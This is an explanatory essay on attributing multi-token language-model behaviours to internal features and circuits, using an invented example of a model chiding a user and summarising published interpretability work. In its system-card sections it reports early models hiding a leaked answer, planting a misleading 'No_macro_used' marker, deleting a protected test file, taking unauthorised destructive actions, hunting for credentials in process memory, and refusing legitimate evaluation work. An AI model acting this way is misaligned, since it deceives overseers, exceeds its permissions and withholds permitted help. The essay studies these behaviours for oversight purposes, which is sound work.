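# Attributing a language model's multi-token behaviour to its internal circuits

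## Tokens, features, circuits and the example of a model chiding a user

A large language model is a neural network that writes text. Its developers set up the training process but do not design the computations that result, so nobody can look up why a model wrote what it did. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those computations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. One of the field's main tools is attribution, which estimates how much each internal component contributed to a chosen number computed from the output.

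That number usually describes a single word. But a model that flatters, deceives or chides a user does so over a sentence or several paragraphs, and it could do the same thing in different words. Explaining such behaviour from the model's internals is newer and less settled than explaining single words, though it uses the same few concepts.

### How a model writes

Models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one; a rare surname such as "Dursley" can take three tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling routine draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, and so on until the routine draws a special token that ends the text. Each run from input to distribution is one forward pass. The whole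 text the model writes in response to a prompt is its completion.

If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the completion, the probability of that completion is a product with one factor for each pass:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each token the model samples becomes part of the input for later tokens. An unlikely token early on can therefore change the rest of the text, and a second run on the same prompt may produce an entirely different completion.

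Suppose that a user writes: "I forgot my sister's birthday again. Write her a short apology." (This example and all its probabilities are inventions, not measurements of a real model.) The model writes the apology. It then either stops or adds a reproach to the user, with these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token after the apology | Probability | How the text might go on |
|---|---|---|
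| end of text | 0.70 | (nothing more) |
| "Honestly" | 0.12 | "Honestly, this is what calendars are for." |
| "Next" | 0.10 | "Next time, care enough to write the date down." |
| "She" | 0.08 | "She deserved better from you." |

For simplicity, we assume that every completion that continues past the apology chides the user. The probability of chiding is then 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.30.

Chiding is a behaviour, meaning a property of a completion that many different wordings can share. The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the completions that show it. In this example, three openings cover all of those completions. A real model has too many to list, so researchers estimate the probability by sampling completions and counting how many show the behaviour.

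Suppose the model samples "Honestly". We can ask why it wrote that word, or why it wrote a reproach at all. For the first question, "Next" and "She" are alternatives to "Honestly", and the probability to explain is 0.12. For the second, we group the three openings together, so the only alternative is to stop, and the probability to explain is 0.30. An answer to one question may not answer the other.

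*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) draws a better-known distinction, between research into why a model made one particular decision and research into how it solves a general class of problems. Both questions about the birthday prompt are of the first kind, since they concern a single prompt, but they differ in how much of the output counts as the decision.

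### Inside a forward pass

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: each of its several heads gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, and brings in a mixture of what their vectors hold. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works within a position and transforms the vector there without drawing on any other. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Rai and colleagues write, leaving out some technical details, as

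$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $f_i^l$ that of the MLP. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

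In the birthday example, attention heads could carry information from the user's word "again" to the position where the apology ends, and the MLPs at that position could then process it. Because each component only adds its output, the vector that determines whether the model stops or continues with "Honestly" is the sum of the last token's initial vector and the outputs of every head and MLP at that position. Without this additive form, it would make much less sense to ask how much each component contributed.

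The network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, while its weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. Single neurons are poor units for describing activations because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Attention heads have the same fault. Many researchers therefore work with features, which some papers call "latents". A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to stand for one concept. For example, at the end of the apology the activations might have a large component along a direction for blame and another along a direction for family occasions.

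To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. A transcoder has the same build but a different job, which is to imitate one of the model's MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give equations that, with a small change of notation, fit both:

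$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{y}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input vector and $z$ lists how active each feature is; ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Training minimises $\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so that few features are active at once. The target $y$ is $x$ itself for an SAE, whereas for a transcoder $x$ is the MLP's input and $y$ is its output.

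An SAE thus describes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. This difference matters when tracing a chain of features through the layers. Two SAE features on either side of an MLP are connected through all of its neurons, and the strength of that connection varies with the input in ways that are hard to summarise. With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation times a number that depends only on the weights.

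Researchers judge how far features stand for single concepts by inspecting them. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which kind each one was. They saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) argue that both kinds of auxiliary network often fail to reproduce the model's activations, and so may misdescribe what the model does. They prefer to trace the model's own heads and MLPs.

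A circuit is a set of internal components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. The components can be either kind of unit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the term to a 2020 definition in which the components were features. Later researchers extended it to include heads and MLPs.

### Estimates and experiments

Suppose a feature for blame is active as the apology ends. To test whether it contributed to what came next, one can ablate it, by removing its contribution or setting it to a baseline value, and see what changes. The choice of baseline can affect the results. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results when they set components to zero, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average value, so they used an average over reference sentences instead. According to *CircuitKIT*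 (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit research, the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

Another experiment is steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model writes, then checking whether the completions show the behaviour. A second model, called a judge, can score the completions; Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used GPT-5 for this in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Steering shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it did in the original completion. For example, adding a feature that was inactive on the birthday prompt might still make the model reproach the user.

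Both experiments take at least one extra run of the model for each feature, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with an SAE of two million latents. Attribution is the shortcut. Let $S$ be the target score, meaning the number to attribute, for instance the log-probability of "Honestly". (What to use for $S$ when the behaviour is chiding is a harder choice.) Let $a$ be the activation of the feature and $\bar{a}$ its baseline. Ablation would lower the score by $S(a)-S(\bar{a})$, and attribution replaces that difference with a straight-line estimate:

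$$S(a)-S(\bar{a})\;\approx\;(a-\bar{a})\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the slopes for all the features at once. If the blame feature has an activation of 4, a baseline of 1 and a slope of 0.2 (again, invented numbers), its attribution is 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6. If the estimate is right, ablating the feature would lower the log-probability of "Honestly" by 0.6, reducing its probability from 0.12 to about 0.066.

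The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between 1 and 4. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that when the activation sits on the flat part of a curve, the slope is close to zero, and so is the attribution, even though a full ablation would have a large effect. A refinement called integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points on the way to the baseline, but it requires more passes.

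A feature with a high attribution is therefore a candidate cause, which an experiment has to confirm. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues treat attribution graphs the same way in an overview by researchers from several AI laboratories. An attribution graph shows the features that lead to an output on one prompt and the estimated effects between them. Researchers use it to form hypotheses, which they then test with interventions.

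### How circuit research settled on the single next token

Yao and Prakash (2024) recount in *Circuit Discovery* that before 2022, interpretability researchers mostly studied particular features or neurons and did not try to follow a task from input to output. Wang and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit they found has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Surprisingly, when the researchers ablated the heads that do the copying, other heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. A component can therefore matter on a prompt even though removing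 it changes the output little.

"Interpretability in the Wild" mainly used the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens. The logit difference leaves out all of these except the wrong name. A circuit found with this metric can therefore explain why the model scores "Mary" above "John", but not why it writes a name there at all.

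A year later Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the procedure that such studies had come to share. Researchers pick a behaviour, build a set of prompts that bring it out, choose a metric and decide what counts as a component. Then they patch, overwriting activations with values from altered prompts that lack the crucial cue, and discard every connection that turns out not to matter. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It works backwards from the output and cuts each connection whose removal shifts the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model continues with a later year. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Any number from "18" to "99"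 is a right answer, and the metric pools the probabilities of these answers, each of which is still one token long.

Researchers had good reasons for keeping to such tasks. Conmy and colleagues expected a clearly defined behaviour to give a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague one. A one-token answer is also easy to score, which is one reason *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives for reusing indirect object identification four years on. Methods have since become much faster. Wu and Barez timed ACDC at about five hours for one prompt on GPT-2 Large, against less than ten seconds for methods that estimate the effect of every connection by attribution. The form of the answer has changed less. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers six tasks, from addition to a benchmark of hard knowledge questions, and pairs every prompt with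 one target token.

Wu and Barez explain how a model answers individual multiple-choice questions, where the output is a letter such as "A". They wrote in 2025 that all existing circuit discovery methods were also limited to single tokens, which they attributed to the difficulty of tracing an output to components across many forward passes. The birthday example shows this difficulty. The model produces the word "Honestly" in one forward pass, so a backward pass can compute the gradients behind it. The full reproach takes one forward pass per token, and each token is drawn at random before the next pass begins. An ordinary gradient cannot flow through that random draw.

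## Why explaining one word can miss the cause of a behaviour

Explaining a whole reproach takes more work than explaining the word "Honestly", and the extra work is worthwhile only when explaining the word isn't enough. Explaining the word isn't enough for many safety questions, because the model could have done the same thing in other words.

### Other words would have done

Suppose we forbid "Honestly" as the next token after the apology. The sampling routine gives it a probability of zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one again. The probability of chiding becomes

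$$\frac{0.10+0.08}{0.70+0.10+0.08}=\frac{0.18}{0.88}\approx 0.20$$

"Honestly" opened 40% of the reproaches, but forbidding it only lowers the share of completions that reproach the user from 30% to 20%. Forbidding "Next" as well lowers it to 0.08/0.78, or about 10%. A real model can begin a reproach in far more than three ways, so forbidding one of them would usually matter even less.

Attribution can mislead for the same reason. Imagine two features, one for casual tone and one for blame, with these (invented) effects when we ablate them:

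| Next token | No ablation | Without the tone feature | Without the blame feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| "Next" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| "She" | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.053 |
| end of text | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Any reproach** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Ablating the tone feature lowers the log-probability of "Honestly" by ln(0.12/0.04), about 1.10, while ablating the blame feature lowers it by ln(0.12/0.08), about 0.41. The tone feature therefore ranks first as an explanation of the word. But removing it would not reduce the chiding, because it only moves probability from one reproach to another.

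Explaining every word of the reproach, instead of just the first, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model has already written "Next time, care enough to write the date". The next word is very likely to be "down", and it would be about as likely if a person had typed the sentence up to that point. An attribution for "down" will therefore lead mostly to "write the date" and reveal little about why the model began to reproach the user. In a real model, the choice might come slightly later than the first word, since "Next time" could also lead to "I can remind you a week ahead". But once the reproach is clearly under way, most of the remaining words just finish the sentence.

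Researchers who trace answers back to the prompt have met a similar difficulty. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* reports that existing tools, built for short answers, tend to attribute an answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning instead of the original input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by estimating how much each generated token drew on the tokens before it, then following those contributions back to the prompt. The resulting attributions were more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. Both papers attribute answers to parts of the prompt rather than to internal features, but attribution to features could similarly give too much weight to those active on the reproach's own words.

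### What the explanation is for

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They list monitoring a system for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying its internal mechanisms among those goals.

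First, an explanation of why the model wrote "Honestly" does little to help us predict whether it will also chide a user who has missed a dentist's appointment, since that reproach might begin "You really should have". If the cause is a blame feature that responds to users who admit to repeating a mistake, we can predict that the model will chide this user too if the prompt contains "again", and will do so less often without that word. This prediction may be wrong, but we can test it.

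Banning the word "Honestly" to remove the chiding leaves two thirds of it in place and also blocks harmless sentences such as "Honestly, the blue one suits you better." Suppressing a shared cause of the chiding could remove more of it and do less damage elsewhere, if that cause does not also support behaviour we want to keep.

Explaining the whole behaviour can also help us recognise its cause in other transcripts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied two models with different faults. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they compared whole completions with and without the fault, and they identified the same SAE feature as the most likely cause. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature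 they tested. They call it the "provocative" feature because it is associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming" and with incendiary political writing. Someone who started from individual words in a flattering answer would have had little reason to connect it with misaligned health advice. We can learn less from these experiments about removing the feature, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing report how steering affected the two faults but not the models' ordinary answers.

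### Whole behaviours in Anthropic's system cards

AI developers publish system cards to describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Two Anthropic cards from 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and Claude Mythos Preview (April), include investigations of model internals and show what kind of question safety investigators ask in practice. Much of the evidence comes from early versions of these models.

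The investigators looked at which SAE features were active in a transcript. They also used an activation verbalizer (the February card calls it an "activation oracle"), a version of the model that they trained to describe the activations at one token in ordinary language. Anthropic warns that these descriptions may include invented details, but regards it as solid evidence that the activations represent a concept if the concept comes up consistently, especially at several tokens.

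Anthropic investigated cases where a model replied in the wrong language. In one, a user wrote in English that their mother was sleeping in the next room while they sat drinking vodka at 3 AM, and an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The investigators wanted to explain why it wrote in Russian at all, rather than why it chose a particular first word. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the user had mentioned vodka, and at "sitting" the oracle described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. Anthropic examined five such transcripts, each with a different language, and found that the model represented the language of its reply long before it wrote any of it. This suggests that the model had guessed the user's native language. However, the evidence is correlational. The investigators do not report suppressing the Russia feature to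 see whether the model would then reply in English.

In a more serious case, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid suspicion. The investigators wanted to know whether the search was an accident and whether the model registered what it did next as cheating.

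Anthropic found no concerning features active while the model wrote the query. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. When the model set the confidence interval, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described an effort to cheat while keeping deniability. Anthropic concluded that the model had found the answer by accident but covered this up deliberately. That conclusion depends on how the activations changed over the whole episode, so an attribution for any single word of the model's answer would have been a poor way to reach it. Still, active features only show what the model represented, and Anthropic reports no steering for this episode to test whether those representations caused the concealment.

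It did run such tests on destructive actions, meaning operations that are hard to reverse and that the user had not properly authorised, such as deleting files, overwriting another developer's work or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. These actions share no single command. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step, had the model continue many times, and measured how often it did something destructive. They then repeated this while steering with various directions, including "emotion vectors" derived from the model's activations on stories about characters feeling particular emotions.

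Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, the vectors for emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" were also more active just before a destructive action than before a pause to think. Anthropic found the result somewhat unexpected. An analyst who had asked only why the model typed a particular delete command could easily have attributed it to the file name and the user's request, and missed the role of the emotion vectors.

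### Objections

Some behaviours do depend mainly on one token. Suppose "Honestly" had a probability of 0.29 on the birthday prompt and all other chiding replies together had 0.01. Forbidding the word would then reduce chiding from 30% to 0.01/0.71, or about 1.4%, and explaining the word would come close to explaining the behaviour. Refusals may work like this if a model nearly always begins them in the same way. Single-token methods are better in such cases because they are simpler and need less compute.

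The Opus 4.6 card describes a case where this kind of method corrected a mistaken first impression. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematical problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the investigators suspected a deliberate lie. They then computed an attribution graph for the number the model had reported. It showed that a mechanism promoting 492, based on the tool's result, had competed with a stronger one promoting the answer that the model had already worked out while reading the question. The wrong report therefore came from the model attending to its earlier answer, and Anthropic found no need to assume an intention to deceive.

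But deception features were also active after the model had written 491, and when the investigators had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy afterwards. The graph shows how the model produced the number, but determining whether it then left uncorrected a statement that it represented as false requires examining the rest of the transcript.

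Explaining the first word of a refusal does not show whether the model's stated reason is honest. Opus 4.6 refused to help a researcher make test prompts look more like real use, saying that this would undermine safety evaluations. The purpose was to improve those evaluations, so the reason was odd, and the investigators wondered whether it was a cover story. They found features for harmful and deceptive requests active on the user's message, before the reply began. Where the model gave its reason, they found no further features for concealment or false excuses. They concluded that the model had refused because it represented the request as harmful. An explanation of the first word might have found the same features on the prompt, but it would not have covered the later words where the model gave its reason.

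Another objection is that single-token scores are exact, whereas a behaviour is a category the analyst has made up. The model computes the log-probability of "Honestly", and anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt should get the same value. To measure chiding, somebody has to decide whether "She deserved better from you" is a reproach to the user or sympathy for the sister. If we call it sympathy, the probability of chiding falls from 0.30 to 0.22, and we can't determine which figure is right by sampling more. The category may also combine completions that have different causes, in which case there is no single mechanism to find.

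This objection is serious, but an exact score is little help if it measures the wrong thing. Single-token scores also involve choices, such as which wrong name to compare with "Mary" in the indirect object task. An analyst can vary the definition of the behaviour and check whether the explanation changes.

In one of the Mythos Preview experiments, the model needed credentials that it did not have and searched the machine for them, eventually trying to extract them from the memory of a running process. The investigators steered the model with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening the feature reduced the searching, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model often refused and flagged the task as unsafe. If the investigators had measured only the rate of searching, the two interventions would have looked alike,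 but they could tell them apart because they also measured refusals.

Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and the idea that it is bad. In some other settings, moderately strengthening these features made the bad action more common, and the model mostly refused only at higher strengths. Suppressing a feature because it is active during misbehaviour could therefore also weaken a safeguard.

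A behaviour does not always have a general cause. Cheating on tasks became more common during the later stages of Mythos Preview's training, and Anthropic had difficulty linking this and similar changes to particular internal representations. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour was more informative than looking for an abstract mechanism. Anthropic concluded that at least some of the changes may be best understood through training examples that rewarded closely related behaviour.

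The most practical objection is that reading the transcript may be enough. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit. Reasoning models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* counts monitoring behaviour through this text as a form of interpretability. Potts, himself an interpretability researcher, would rely mainly on adversarial behavioural testing if he had to assess a model's risks in the near term. He would still invest in interpretability because he expects behavioural tests to fail as scenarios become higher-impact and more adversarial. The GPT-4o case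 does not directly support that forecast.

The Mythos Preview card offers some evidence that a model's internals can reveal what its transcript leaves out. The model had to complete a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Its written reasoning did not mention anyone checking the work, but the verbalizer's descriptions at those tokens mentioned a compliance marker and a trick to mislead code checks. A careful reader might have suspected this from the variable's name. Anthropic did not test whether these hidden representations affected what the model wrote, and the verbalizer can confabulate, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

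In the leaked-answer episode, reading the model's reasoning would have uncovered most of the cover-up, since the model openly reasoned that its interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence was more useful for judging whether the original search was an accident. But the conclusion that it was rests partly on features that were *not* active, and an SAE may lack the relevant feature. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that it was not supposed to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, yet Anthropic's investigators found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned one. The inactive features during the search query are therefore weaker evidence of an accident than the active ones are of a deliberate cover-up.

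## Turning a behaviour into a number that can be attributed

Attribution always explains a number. For the word "Honestly", that number is the log-probability the model assigns to it. The model outputs no such number for chiding, so an analyst has to construct one, and a feature that ranks first under one measure can rank last under another.

Let $c$ be the text so far (in the birthday example, the user's request and the finished apology) and let $y=y_1,\dots,y_T$ be what the model writes after it. The main candidates for the target score are:

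| Target score | Formula | What it explains in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the next token | $\log P(v\mid c)$ | why "Honestly" |
| Difference between two tokens | $\log P(v\mid c)-\log P(w\mid c)$ | why "Honestly" and not "Next" |
| Log-probability of a completion | $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid c,y_{<t})$ | why this exact reproach |
| Difference between two completions | $\log P(y\mid c)-\log P(y'\mid c)$ | why this reproach and not silence |
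| A judge's average score | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid c)}[J(y)]$ | why the model chides as often as it does |
| Activation of an internal feature | $a_f$ | why a feature for reproach is active |

### Scores for a single token

The log-probability of a token $v$ is its logit $\ell_v$ minus a term that every token shares:

$$\log P(v\mid c)=\ell_v-\log\sum_u e^{\ell_u}$$

Computing a token's log-probability takes one forward pass and no judgement from the analyst. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the measure's faults in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Once the model gives a token a probability near 1, the log-probability can hardly rise further, even if the logit does. A rise may come from a component that promotes the token or from one that suppresses competing tokens, and those are probably different mechanisms. The log-probability also doesn't distinguish a component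 that promotes only "Honestly" from one that promotes every reproach.

Subtracting the log-probability of a second token $w$ cancels the shared term and leaves $\ell_v-\ell_w$, the logit difference that researchers used for "Mary" and "John". Heimersheim and Nanda trust this score most when several scores disagree. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each one shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. In contrast, adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference can still mislead if $w$ is likely to begin with, because an intervention that damages the model and flattens its predictions will make $w$ less likely and so raise the difference without promoting $v$. Checking both tokens separately avoids this mistake.

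The choice of score affects the attribution even when the token stays the same. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) attributed the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated tokens to the tokens of the prompt. The correlations between the resulting prompt-token rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Log-probability and probability can give different rankings because Nguyen used integrated gradients, which average gradients over many points. At any one point, the two gradients differ only by a constant factor, the probability itself, which cannot change a ranking. But this factor varies from point to point, so the averages can rank the tokens differently.

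### Two features under four scores

In another invented example, ablating a casual-tone feature changes the probabilities of "Honestly", "Next" and "She" from 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.02, 0.17 and 0.11. Their sum, which is the probability of chiding, stays at 0.30. Ablating a reproach feature divides all three probabilities by ten, so the probability of chiding falls to 0.03 and the probability of stopping rises from 0.70 to 0.97.

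For chiding as a whole we can use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the log-probability of chiding minus that of not chiding. Each ablation lowers the scores by these amounts:

| Target score | Without the tone feature | Without the reproach feature |
|---|---|---|
| log-probability of "Honestly" | 1.79 | 2.30 |
| "Honestly" minus "Next" | 2.32 | 0 |
| "Honestly" minus end of text | 1.79 | 2.63 |
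| log-odds of chiding | 0 | 2.63 |

The word's log-probability barely separates the two features. Comparing "Honestly" with "Next" is worse, because both words open a reproach, so the reproach feature gets no attribution. Comparing "Honestly" with the end of the text is better but still gives the tone feature a large share. Only the score for the behaviour gives the tone feature zero attribution.

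The probability of chiding would also have separated these two features, but log-odds are more useful for comparing prompts, because the same change in log-odds moves the probability of a rare behaviour by very few percentage points. The reproach feature's change of 2.63 in log-odds takes chiding from 30% to 3% here, but would take it from 1% to about 0.07%.

We could compute the last row of the table only because we assumed that every continuation chides and that there are three ways to begin. Pooling tokens like this works for some real tasks. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used prompts such as "roses, and other", which a model can continue correctly in several ways. They added up the probabilities of the acceptable answers and subtracted the probabilities of the answers to an altered prompt. We can't do the same for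 chiding in general, because nobody can list all the continuations that chide.

### Scores for whole completions

The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its attribution target, though it attributes the sum to input tokens rather than internal circuits. Using the sum avoids the problem of random sampling because the text is already fixed. The model can process the whole completion in one forward pass, and a backward pass then gives the gradients.

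The drawback is that the score applies to only one wording. Suppose the model has written "Honestly, this is what" and gives "calendars" a probability of 0.20, and ablating a stationery feature lowers this to 0.02. The log-probability of the full sentence falls by 2.30. Ablating the reproach feature would cause the same fall if it made only the first word less likely, by the same factor. But without the stationery feature, the model would write "reminders" or "diaries" instead and still chide the user.

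Longer completions also have lower summed log-probabilities, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens. This doesn't change the ranking of attributions for a single completion, because it rescales them all equally, but it does change the weights in a difference between two completions. Suppose the reproach about calendars has ten tokens, including punctuation and the end-of-text token, and the alternative is to stop at once, which takes one token. Ablating the reproach feature lowers the summed difference by 2.63, of which 2.30 comes from the reproach and 0.33 from stopping. After averaging, the reproach contributes only 0.23, which is less than the 0.33 from stopping.

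Taking the difference between two completions, like taking the difference between two tokens, tends to cancel whatever makes both likelier. The choice of alternative matters here too, because subtracting one reproach from another would remove most of what we want to explain. Averaging over many pairs of completions, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do, reduces the influence of any particular wording.

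Kisako and colleagues tested how much can change between the first token and the full answer. They had found circuits in Qwen3-8B by scoring only the first token, and then measured how well the same circuits reproduced the model's preference for the complete answer. Their score was the difference in average log-probability per token:

$$\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{|y|}-\frac{\log P(y'\mid x)}{|y'|}$$

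Here $y$ is the correct answer, $y'$ is the answer to an altered prompt, and $|y|$ and $|y'|$ are their lengths in tokens. The results changed little for arithmetic written out in words. Another task was to name the first term to calculate in an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5. The answer is "2 * 5", but the first-token score covers only the "2". Circuits for grammatical tasks such as subject-verb agreement appeared to support the parsing of arithmetic to some extent when scored on the first token, but most of them did noticeably worse when scored on the complete answer. The researchers suggest that the full expression may simply be a harder test than its first number. They did not search for new circuits using the longer score, so the experiment cannot show whether such a search would have found different components.

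*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) makes a similar distinction for patching experiments. It links per-token scores to local, stepwise effects, and a joint score for the sequence to dependencies between tokens. Both kinds of score still concern particular strings of text.

### Scoring what the text does

To cover many wordings, one can sample completions and have a judge give each a score $J(y)$. If the judge gives 1 to a reproach and 0 to anything else, the average over all possible completions is the probability of chiding:

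$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid c)}[J(y)]=\sum_y P(y\mid c)\,J(y)$$

The fraction of sampled responses that show the behaviour is the most direct score, but it is noisy. With 100 samples and a true rate of 0.30, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/100}$, or about 0.046, so a feature that changes the rate by two or three percentage points would be hard to detect. Repeating the measurement for each of two million features is impractical. Computing a gradient of the average requires a method such as policy gradients, because ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the sampling step.

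An average also hides differences between completions. On a finer scale, mild reproaches scored 0.4 in half of the completions give the same average as harsh reproaches scored 1.0 in a fifth of them. A judge that sees only the text may also be unable to distinguish a lie from a mistake, which limits the score's use for measuring deception.

Researchers who attribute generated text to parts of the prompt have compared several ways of turning that text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) presents MExGen, which removes sentences, phrases or words from a document that the model has to summarise or answer questions about. It then measures how the output changes, using a "scalarizer", a function that turns output into a number. One scalarizer is the average log-probability per token of the original output, given the shortened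 document. The others need only text. They compare the original output with a new one that the model writes from the shortened document, for example by the similarity of the two texts' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) or by whether one text entails the other.

For example, a model asked where Beyoncé was born originally answers "She was born and raised in Houston". After one deletion it answers "She was born in Houston", which scores only 0.4 for similarity although it answers the question equally well. Scoring reproaches by their similarity to one original would have the same fault. The offer "Next time, I can remind you to write the date down" might score as closer to "Next time, care enough to write the date down" than the reproach "She deserved better from you" does. Replacing the similarity measure with a judge for chiding would fix this, because the score would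 no longer depend on one original.

For summaries by a small model, the text-only scalarizers ranked the parts of the document quite differently from the log-probability, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58. Two of them, both based on embeddings, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with each other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend the log-probability where it is available, because its explanations did well under every scalarizer they used for evaluation. But in their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% judged the explanations from BERTScore, one of the embedding-based scalarizers, to be more faithful, while 35% favoured those from the log-probability. The survey measured how faithful the explanations seemed, which may differ from how faithful they were.

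### An internal feature or a single letter instead

Another way to avoid scoring text is to choose a number inside the model. Heimersheim and Nanda mention the activation of an important neuron or SAE feature, a head's attention to a certain word, and the projection of the activations onto a probe (a direction trained to detect some property). In the birthday example, the target could be the activation of the reproach feature where the apology ends. An attribution might then show how much the word "again" contributed to that activation. This approach needs no samples and does not depend on how the reproach is worded.

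The attribution explains only why the feature is active, so a separate experiment has to show that the feature affects chiding. It also omits other routes to the same behaviour. Our invented model still chides 3% of the time without the reproach feature, and the result may not include whatever produces those completions.

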